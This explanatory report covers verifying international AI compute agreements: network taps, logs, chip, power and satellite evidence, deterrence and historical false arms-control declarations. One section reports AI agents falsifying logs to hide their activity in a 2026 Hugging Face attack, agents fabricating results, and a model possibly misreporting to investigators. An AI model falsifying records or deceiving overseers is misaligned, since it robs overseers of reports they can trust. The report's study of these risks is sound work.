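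The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with Nvidia H100 servers inside a government-funded research institute. According to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the equipment will run alongside the institute's real workloads. The institute controls the attack plan, and Lucid does not review it in advance. Both parties agree before testing on how to publish the results, including failures. This arrangement makes the results more credible than they would be if Lucid tested its own product.

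Amodo describes both pilots as work in progress and gives no measurements from either. Lucid Computing also offers outside researchers free access to a cabinet in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. According to the company's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the cabinet may not contain any AI chips, so it is mainly useful for testing power, network and physical monitoring.

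Amodo and Lucid would both profit from demand for verification. The most useful results would therefore be failures the institute's attackers find in Lucid's equipment, and measurements of the network traffic that Cankaya's cost estimate depends on.

### Ways around the tap

The design suits serving models better than training them. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, and the tapped cable has to carry little more than text. In a training run across all 100,000 chips, the chips constantly exchange updates. If the verifier tapped only the site's external cables, it would record the data going in and the model coming out, but not the steps in between. Tapping the internal cables would provide more evidence, but they carry so much data that the taps could probably record only a random sample. Amodo is still investigating whether splitters work reliably at such high data rates.

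The list of approved models therefore suits the design best of the three sample rules. A ban on training at a site might also work, because groups of chips that trained a large model together would have to send their updates through the tapped cables, and the operator would have to explain that traffic. A compute cap is harder to verify, since training is allowed up to the limit and the verifier would have to follow the training itself.

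An operator could also try to send data past the tap by radio, by sound or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out the model with 4 × 10^11 parameters would take about 100 years, even at one byte per parameter. But a page of text would take less than half a minute, so the operator could still query a forbidden model a few times. In the sealed room, where the verifier's computers handle the operator's secrets, a leak of even a few bits could matter, but the room is easier to guard because it might hold only three racks.

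All of this depends on physical security. The two sides would have to monitor the cables, the outside of the building, who enters the data centre and what equipment they touch. Cankaya doubts that, in the near future, seals and tamper-resistant parts alone will be enough against a capable state.

Taps record nothing in a building where nobody has installed them, so an operator could still run unlogged chips at an undeclared site.

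### Cost and timing

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If each chip at the example site cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, the hardware would be worth $4 billion and the limits would be $400 million and $40 million. If the chips were divided into 200 groups of 500, the lower limit would allow $200,000 per group for taps, storage, shielding and a share of the sealed room. These are targets, and some components are not yet available cheaply in large numbers. For example, workers still assemble and test the best power-line filters mostly by hand.

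Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months. The design requires no new AI chips, so the verifier would not have to wait for on-chip monitoring. From an engineering point of view, the design could serve as an interim measure if the pilots succeed.

Political agreement could take longer. A government would have to let a rival install devices and sensors in its most valuable data centres, and perhaps post guards there. That is closer to on-site inspection than to self-reporting, and states that have only just begun to talk are unlikely to start with it.

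An operator could take the first step alone by tapping its own cables, storing the traffic and publishing hashes of it every day. It could not later change those records without detection, and they could be examined in a sealed room built after an agreement. But until the verifier installed its own taps, it would have to trust the operator that the hashes covered all the traffic.

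## False entries, missing entries and undeclared computers

Until a verifier can install its own taps, it has to work from the records an operator hands over. Those records may have any of five faults, and no single check exposes them all. The operator may have changed an entry later, written a false one in the first place, left work out, shown different logs to different readers, or never declared one of its data centres.

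| Fault | What exposes it | What cannot expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator changed an entry after committing to it | Comparing the log with a root that an outsider holds | Power meters, satellite images |
| The entry was false when the operator made it | Rerunning a random sample of the work; comparing totals with chip counts and electricity use | Hashes, signatures, witnesses |
| The operator left work at a declared site out of the log | Accounting for all chip-hours; taps the verifier supplies; staff testimony | Hashes; any number of spot checks on logged work |
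| Different readers received different logs | Comparing roots, directly or through witnesses | Proofs that each reader checks alone |
| The operator never declared the facility | Chip sales, satellite images, grid data, staff testimony, intelligence | Any log or device at a declared site |

A verifier that holds an old root can be practically certain whether anyone has changed an entry since, but it can never be that certain that no undeclared building exists. The network-tap design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* does not cover undeclared buildings.

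In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's work similarly. The verifier has to check that declared work happened as declared, that declared computers did no undeclared work, and that no undeclared computers exist. It also has to read the declarations for violations, because an operator might honestly report something forbidden, such as releasing a model without the required approval, and hope that nobody notices.

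Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever violation the verifier is least likely to detect. If spot checks would expose a false entry 95% of the time but the verifier would find a hidden data centre only 5% of the time, the system's chance of catching a determined cheat is about 5%. This doesn't hold if the violation that is hardest to detect is also much more expensive than the others, as building a hidden data centre might be.

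### What one per cent leaves out

In a year, the example site can perform

4 × 10^19 FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

If 1% of that is missing from the log, the gap is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. That 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all year, or the whole site running for less than four days.

Spot checks are no use here, because the verifier can draw only segments that are in the log.

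How complete a log must be depends on the limit it is meant to support. The limit divided by the site's yearly capacity is the share of the year that one forbidden run would take.

| Limit on one training run | Share of the site's year | Time on the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 79% | 289 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9% | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.8% | 2.9 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.08% | 7 hours |

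All four limits are within the range researchers have proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the operator has to account for about 92% of the site's compute for the year before the remainder is too small for a forbidden run. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it has to account for more than 99.9%.

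Honest operators would struggle to meet the stricter figure. Suppose 3% of the chips at the example site are waiting for repair at any time. Those chips could have performed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year if they had been working, so the verifier needs evidence that they were out of order. A gap of that size is tolerable for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but it is almost four times a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

Small violations can also add up. An operator might do 6 × 10^25 FLOP of unlogged training at a declared site and the same amount at an undeclared one, then combine the results in one model. Neither part reaches the cap of 10^26 FLOP, but together they exceed it. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the alarm for each kind of violation at half the overall limit. Each part of this run would then exceed the alarm level of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

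### Chip sales

To find work missing from a log, the verifier needs a total that the operator did not supply. Suppose again that the operator logs only 90,000 of its 100,000 chips. The log then covers 788 million chip-hours in a year, but the site had 876 million.

If an operator declares 90,000 chips but the manufacturer reports that it delivered 100,000, the operator has to show the inspectors the other 10,000 or say who bought them. The buyer's own declaration should then include them.

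This works well only if manufacturers hand over their delivery records. *AI chip sales*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, relies on estimates because chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts sales of one Nvidia chip, the A100, at 147,645 for the first quarter of 2022, with a 90% range of 113,423 to 191,482. That range spans about 78,000 chips, nearly eight times the gap of 10,000 chips.

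The same problem exists worldwide. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, ten times the number at the example site. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since nobody has evidence that the missing chips are in one place.

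Chips made after an agreement would be easier to track than those made before it. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore count new chips before they reach customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that even classified government programmes have probably obtained their chips through channels that investigators can trace.

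### Electricity

The electricity meter covers the whole site, including any chips missing from the log. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which are about as fast as those in the example, draw roughly 130 megawatts (MW). If the site had only the 90,000 logged chips, it should draw about 117 MW, so the operator would have to explain the other 13 MW.

Measuring the power is easier than working out how many chips used it. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so by this rule 100,000 of them need 140 MW. That is 10 MW, or about 8%, more than the earlier estimate of 130 MW. The difference is enough to run about 7,700 chips, which could perform almost 10^26 FLOP in a year. The uncertainty in converting power to chips is therefore about as large as the violation the verifier is looking for.

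A verifier could reduce this uncertainty by measuring the site's power while the chips run a job it already knows. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's power consumption as an unsolved research problem. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also caution that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

A verifier also can't tell from the bill how efficiently the chips worked, so it couldn't use the bill to catch an operator that logged 35% of peak speed when its chips ran at 40%. To check the speed, the verifier has to rerun some of the logged work and time it.

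Even so, states may find electricity data easier to exchange than most other evidence because, according to the draft treaty, it is generally less sensitive than other intelligence.

### Satellite images

Satellite images are better for finding data centres than for counting the chips inside them. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching such images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed four smaller ones. A 10 MW site, enough for about 10,000 H100s, needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites have cooling equipment like that on the roofs of hotels and hospitals.

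The 10 MW limit comes from one study with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect sites below it. If the limit is roughly right, satellites are more useful for checking the cap of 10^26 FLOP than the EU's threshold of 10^25. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need 289 days to reach the cap and would be just large enough to notice. A site with 1,000 chips could reach the EU's threshold in the same time, but would probably look like any other commercial building.

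The limit will also get worse as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google data centre in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and 237 MW for its computers. Epoch projects that these will rise to 904,000 H100s and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Each megawatt would then support about 2,290 H100-equivalents instead of 840, so a site that only just escaped notice could do nearly three times as much computing.

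These figures for Omaha show how much outsiders can learn about a single site from images, regulatory filings and a model of its cooling equipment, but they cannot learn what the computers are doing. Epoch writes on its website, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state without its rival's cooperation can learn the broad shape of the rival's investment in computers and power, but cannot reliably learn which computations the rival performs.

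All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before an agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. That share would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. The group describes its uncertainty as substantial, but the two estimates overlap, and both include sites large enough to break the cap within a year.

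### Staff testimony

Employees may know things that meters can't measure, such as which project a computing job belonged to or whether colleagues have moved to an undisclosed site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. How well these programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

The chance that someone reports a hidden run rises with the number of people who know about it. As a rough example, if 100 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 20 people, it is 18%. In a secret project, though, these chances would not be independent, because a government would choose people for their loyalty and could threaten them all at once. The real chance is therefore probably lower,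 though nobody has measured it.

Rewards can make insiders more likely to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which Merrill Lynch misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' money. Three whistleblowers helped bring about a $415 million settlement in 2016 and received $83 million. An AI agreement would need another way to fund rewards, since an international body can't count on collecting fines from a state that has cheated.

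The state might also prevent employees from contacting the verifier, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors talk to everyone, an employee who has something to report attracts less attention. Interviews can also reveal contradictions between accounts, though a well-prepared group may all tell the same lie, and an honest employee may be mistaken. Inspectors can best use testimony to decide where to look next.

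| Evidence | What the verifier learns | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How many chips exist and who bought them | −23% to +30% for one chip in one quarter; about a million chips worldwide without a known owner |
| Electricity | Roughly how many chips a site runs | About 8% between two rules of thumb |
| Satellite images | Where large sites are | Found all sites above 10 MW in one test, but missed smaller ones |
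| Staff testimony | What the work was for; whether other sites exist | Unknown |

The manufacturer's records would be the best evidence of the 10,000 chips missing from the log. The electricity meter would support those records, because the unexplained 13 MW is a little more than the error in the conversion. If only 1,000 chips were missing, the meter would not help, and the verifier would have to rely on delivery records, a physical count or an employee.

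### When cheating does not pay

A verifier does not have to catch every violation if it can make cheating a bad bet. Let p be the chance of detection, L the penalty and G the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

p × L > G.

If a secret training run is worth $10 billion to the operator and the chance of detection is 95%, a penalty above about $10.5 billion is enough to deter it. If the chance is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $200 billion. No fine in the laws described earlier is close to that, and few governments would impose sanctions on that scale over one training run.

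The formula assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even if the verifier catches it. If inspectors can stop the run or make the operator delete the model, cheating pays only when it goes unnoticed, and the condition becomes

p × L > (1 − p) × G.

A penalty of about $530 million is now enough if the chance of detection is 95%, but it must still exceed $190 billion if the chance is 5%. That means early detection greatly reduces the penalty needed under a good verification system, but does little under a poor one. Early detection is also hard, because the whole example site needs only 29 days to reach the cap, so a monthly electricity bill would arrive after the run had finished.

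If the verifier has a 5% chance each year of discovering a secret programme, it has a 40% chance of discovering it within ten years. That might deter a government from running a hidden data centre for a decade, but it would not deter a government that needed the site for only a single run.

Between states, the penalty is uncertain too. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees and the other side ending its own restraint. All of them hurt the state that imposes them, so a cheat may expect that state to back down. If the chance of detection is 95% but only one in five detected violations draws a serious response, the cheat faces a 19% risk of one. A government may also accept almost any penalty if it expects a model to give it lasting military superiority.

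### One false alarm a day

Suppose the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day, and one honest entry in 10,000 fails because of a hardware fault or a rounding difference. The verifier will then get one false alarm a day on average. If one real violation a year also sets off an alarm, that alarm will be one of about 366, and the verifier will have no reason to take it more seriously than the rest. The operator can blame a faulty chip, which will have been the true cause of some earlier alarms.

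One commenter on Cankaya's design for network taps, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, objects that false alarms undermine the whole argument from deterrence. Multiplying the chance of detection by the penalty to estimate deterrence makes sense only if an alarm indicates cheating. If alarms usually come from faults, the verifier will hesitate to impose the penalty, and potential cheats will know this.

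The objection is right about single alarms, but a verifier can also count alarms over a year. At one false alarm a day, it should expect 365 a year, and the total would usually fall between about 330 and 400 by chance. If false entries caused one extra alarm a week, the total would rise to about 417, which would be suspicious, but one extra alarm a month would raise it only to 377, within the normal range. Counting therefore works against persistent cheating, as long as both sides have measured the normal fault rate in advance.

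Repeating the check is more effective. A random fault will probably not happen twice, whereas a false entry fails every time. If faults are independent, the chance that an honest entry fails two checks in a row is one in 100 million. At 10,000 checks a day, that would happen about once in 27 years. But a bug in the verifier's software would cause the same error both times, so the second check should use different hardware and separately written software.

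Better tests also help. *IMMACULATE* describes a method for checking a chatbot's answers whose estimated false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000. At that rate, the verifier would get at most one false alarm every ten days, so it could investigate each one properly.

### Agreed steps for resolving an alarm

Rivals will find it easier to handle an alarm if they have agreed beforehand what happens next. Baker and colleagues propose a series of responses, each more costly than the last. At the example site, they might work like this:

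1. The verifier repeats the check. If the entry fails again, it asks the operator for an explanation, such as a maintenance record for the chips involved.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the verifier investigates the job in question, for instance by drawing another 300 segments from it or interviewing the engineers.
3. The verifier may then demand closer monitoring of the group of chips that did the work, but not of the whole site.
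4. If doubts remain, the operator has to pause those chips.
5. As a last step before treating the case as a serious violation, the other side imposes part of the agreed penalty.

Keeping each step narrow makes it easier to accept. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 500 chips for a day costs $24,000, while pausing all 100,000 costs $4.8 million. Narrow steps also protect against a verifier that raises alarms to see more of the inspected party's work.

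The agreement should set a deadline for each step. Otherwise, an operator could stall by answering questions until a forbidden run was complete. The agreement also has to deal with refusals to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that it could make refusal a violation in itself, and that verifiers could presume the refusing party has something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

Confirming a violation does not always show who is responsible. A company may have deceived its own government, or acted on its orders. Baker and colleagues suggest using the duty to report as a test. A government or cloud provider can usually notice a violation on its own territory or computers before a foreign verifier does. If it reports the violation, it is probably not involved, and if it stays silent, it may be. The test is imperfect because a careless government might miss the violation and stay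 silent too.

### When AI systems write the records

AI agents falsified logs to hide their activity during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to VOA. Other cases suggest that this was not an isolated event. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 the research organisation METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. The count does not show how often agents behave this way, because it does not include the number of tasks they completed honestly.

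An operator should therefore not let an agent keep the only record of its own work. A separate, much simpler program, on a computer the agent cannot reach, can record when jobs start, which files they use and what they send over the network. The agent may add its own account of its work, but the verifier should treat that account as a declaration and check it like any other.

A related risk is that an AI used to read the records could misreport them. Two METR staff members and a contractor investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had far too much material to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their report as saying that they had not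 noticed the model lying, but "are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

The main problem investigators noticed with the AI analysis was credulity, not deceit. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called it "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which quotes him, adds that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. A treaty verifier with millions of entries to read would also be tempted to leave the reading to AI. The verifier could at least measure the risk by planting entries it knows are false and counting how many the AI misses. It could also use models from different developers and have people reread a random sample.

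Falsification by AI agents also makes alarms harder to resolve. Until now, a false entry that no fault could explain suggested that a person had written it. An operator can now blame an agent, and may be telling the truth. To keep operators from always using this excuse to avoid responsibility, an agreement could hold each operator responsible for every entry in its log, whether a person or an agent wrote it, and reduce the penalty if the operator itself discovered and reported the falsification.

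## When arms-control declarations were false

The Soviet Union, Iraq, North Korea and Syria all made declarations about their weapons that later evidence contradicted. That evidence took between two months and 17 years to emerge, depending largely on whether inspectors had anything to test.

### The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing or possessing biological weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1975 the Soviet government declared that it possessed no biological weapons.

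The Soviet Union was in fact expanding its biological weapons programme. Besides its military laboratories, it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian research centres but worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

An accident gave outsiders their first strong evidence. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States in 1988, and some American scientists found it plausible. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the false declaration. American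 researchers who visited Sverdlovsk that year found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

In 1986 the convention's members agreed to exchange yearly reports, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The reports were meant to prevent or reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", as a speaker reminded members at a UN meeting in August 2025. The Soviet Union submitted reports from 1987 but left out its weapons programme. In 1991 the members added a form about past programmes. Russia used it the following year, more than two years after Pasechnik defected, to admit offensive work between 1946 and March 1992.

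Many members still submit no report. They submitted 106 reports in 2023, the first time the number passed 100, and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events (2025), which follows the convention's meetings. With almost 190 members, that is a participation rate of about 60%. The rate has risen for most of the past decade, but it does not measure whether the reports are true. Shearer, Potter and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University add that hardly anyone analyses the reports and that outsiders cannot read many of them, because each state decides whether to publish its own.

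The members are still discussing whether to add verification. A working group is to develop measures on compliance and verification, possibly including legally binding ones, under a mandate reproduced by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Its December 2025 session ended without an agreed final report, and the chair scheduled another session for February 2026, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

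### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects it. Iraq declared its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Thome (1992), a former member of the agency's Iraq team, writes that before 1991 everything the IAEA knew about Iraq came from two inspections a year at Tuwaitha.

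From the early 1980s, Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium for weapons at sites it had not declared. It used electromagnets at one and was developing centrifuges at another.

The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, Iraq accepted a Security Council resolution that required it to declare everything and admit inspectors anywhere. Its declaration of 27 April mostly repeated what it had already told the IAEA, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Meanwhile, Iraqi personnel buried the electromagnetic equipment, dug it up and drove it from site to site.

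In late June inspectors tracked the equipment to military camps. Guards kept them waiting at the front gate of one camp while a convoy left by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots as the inspectors took photographs. The IAEA reported that the photographs supported a strong suspicion of undeclared uranium work. Within days Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme, which had begun about ten years earlier.

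Inspectors in Iraq had the right to go anywhere, but they still needed years to get a full account. In August 1991 the Security Council expressed "grave concern" about what Iraq was still withholding, according to a timeline by the Washington Institute. Iraq maintained until 1995 that it had done its centrifuge work at Tuwaitha. In August of that year Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. An IAEA document from 1995 records that Iraq confirmed the work had taken place at Rashdiya, a suburb of Baghdad, as the agency had long believed. In a paper that the IAEA circulated in 1997, Iraq reported that it had last amended its "final" declaration on 3 August 1997.

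The visits to Tuwaitha could show whether Iraq's declared material was still there, but not whether Iraq had declared everything. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that this system of checking declared material repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. However, none of the weapons programmes concerned produced a weapon before outsiders discovered it or the state abandoned it.

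The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to sign. Besides nuclear material, a state that signs must declare things such as uranium mines, research on enrichment, all buildings on its nuclear sites, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. To hide an enrichment plant, the state has to keep it out of several declarations that inspectors can compare. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces to check for particles of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away completely.

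Even so, the protocol gives inspectors fewer rights than they had in Iraq after the war. A former inspector says in an interview recorded by the American laboratory PNNL that no state would agree to the Iraq inspection rights in an ordinary treaty.

When a state applies the protocol fully, the IAEA can reach what it calls a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country has remained in peaceful use. It had done so for 72 countries by the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. The conclusion means inspectors found no sign of undeclared material, which doesn't prove there is none. A state can stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in February 2021 after applying it for five years.

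### North Korea's 100 grams

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. It declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods taken from its small reactor at Yongbyon. It claimed to have done this in a single campaign in the spring of 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the sealed boxes where technicians had handled the purified metal. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes what laboratories in Austria, other European countries and the United States found.

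The wipe samples worked as a clock. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241, with half of it gone after about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero. After t years, the share of the original plutonium-241 that has turned into americium is

1 − 2^(−t/14.3).

For plutonium separated in the spring of 1990, this comes to about 9% two years later. The share would be about 14% for plutonium from 1989 and 5% for 1991. The IAEA's analysis pointed to separate campaigns in all three years.

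The waste did not match the plutonium either. If both had come from the same fuel rods, they should have contained the same proportion of plutonium-240. The proportions differed, which suggested that North Korea had processed other rods as well. The samples also indicated that the fuel had been irradiated more than declared, and so would have contained more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but it did not account for the wipe samples.

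The samples did not show how much plutonium was missing from the report. It could be a few tens of grams at most if it came from a research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the Yongbyon reactor. Using intelligence as well as the inspectors' findings, Albright gives a range of 6 to 13 kilograms, or 60 to 130 times the declared amount. He warns that such estimates may be high because nobody wanted to underestimate the stock.

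To narrow the range, the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites. Satellite photographs taken over several years showed that workers had piled earth around a two-storey building until its lower floor became a basement. Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992, before they saw the photographs, and had noticed only one floor. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the site was military and that the request relied on information from a third party.

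*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) dates the first inconsistencies to July 1992, two months after North Korea's declaration. On 1 April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance. Inspectors needed to select fuel rods by their position in the core to reconstruct the reactor's history, but in the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel too quickly for them to do so. The IAEA has never established how much plutonium the 1992 declaration left out.

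### Syria's amended declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed more than 1,100 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared 27 production facilities and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has verified that all of them were destroyed.

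Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete, and inspectors began questioning it in 2014. Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times without satisfying them, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The OPCW closed only seven of the 26 issues it listed.

Syria's use of the weapons provided stronger evidence. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, three years after the last declared chemicals had left the country. Syria had therefore either kept undeclared sarin or made more, as Al-Bab (2025), a website on Middle Eastern politics, points out. The OPCW's members gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities involved and suspended its voting rights when it did not.

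After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors into sites and arranged interviews with former weapons experts. The change of government did not cancel Syria's treaty obligations, as OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) notes. By May 2026, nearly 13 years after Syria's original declaration, the inspectors had information that more than 100 locations besides the 26 declared ones might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. At several of these they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

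Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. The same OPCW report mentions 75 undeclared cylinders that vanished from a location near Aleppo. The Syrian army is investigating their disappearance.

In June 2026 Syria's new government amended the declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. The OPCW's council restored Syria's rights in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August.

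The account is still incomplete. In May the OPCW wrote that it could not consider the declaration "accurate and complete". The organisation's head, Sabrina Dallafior, reported "important progress" in November, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). However, the newspaper's Arabic edition reports that earlier that month a team had identified more equipment that Syria had probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons. Syria has given the inspectors more than 100,000 pages of documents. Russia, Assad's former ally, disputes the findings against his government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

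### What a tamper-evident log would have exposed

A tamper-evident log would have guarded against secret changes to a declaration after it was submitted, but as far as anyone knows, none of the four governments made any. The treaty bodies and other members held copies, and Syria made its amendments openly.

| Case | Main fault | Time until exposure | What a tamper-evident log could have added |
|---|---|---|---|
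| Soviet Union | Left out the entire programme | 17 years until the admission | Nothing, since no outsider would have received a log from the secret institutes |
| Iraq | Left out whole sites | About ten years | Nothing about the hidden sites |
| North Korea | Gave a false history of a declared plant | Two months; true amount still unknown | Operating records fixed before inspectors took samples |
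| Syria | Left out weapons and sites | Doubts within a year or so; weapons found after nearly 13 years | Little, since the OPCW had every version |

North Korea is the exception. Its reactor had run since 1986, but it gave the IAEA its account only in 1992 and produced few operating records to support it. If it had sent the IAEA a hash of its reactor and plant records every evening from the start, it would have had to invent false entries at the time to hide the reprocessing campaigns of 1989 and 1991, without knowing which samples inspectors would take years later. The hashes would have stopped North Korea from adjusting the records afterwards to fit the laboratory results, though they would not have exposed the lie.

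The North Korean case also shows that testing a declared site can reveal undeclared work. The inspectors sampled only what North Korea showed them, yet the samples contained traces of campaigns it had not mentioned. The equivalent for AI would be a saved model state that the verifier cannot reproduce from the logged training, which would suggest that some of the training took place elsewhere or used other data.

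But AI chips leave much less evidence. Plutonium dust stayed in the sealed boxes for years and could still be dated. A chip that spent last year on a forbidden training run looks the same as one that served customers, and an operator can delete the saved states in minutes. An AI verifier that arrives two years late may have nothing to sample, so it needs to collect evidence while the chips are working or make the operator commit to records and keep the files.

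The three governments that left out whole sites deceived outsiders for far longer than North Korea did. Most of the missing facts came out only after a defection, a lost war and the fall of a government, and an AI agreement cannot count on any of these. Detection that slow would be useless for a compute cap, because the 100,000-chip data centre could finish a forbidden run in 29 days.

### The case for weak declarations

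Despite this record, declarations that a government can't verify are still worth having, partly because they give inspectors something to contradict. The americium results were damaging because North Korea had claimed a single campaign in 1990. If it had declared only that its programme was peaceful, evidence of three campaigns would not have contradicted the declaration.

The same applies to the 10,000 chips missing from the example site's log. The manufacturer's delivery records are evidence against the operator only because it declared 90,000 chips. If it had declared nothing, the records would show only that it bought chips, which is legal. Declarations should therefore include specific numbers and dates, preferably ones outsiders may later be able to check.

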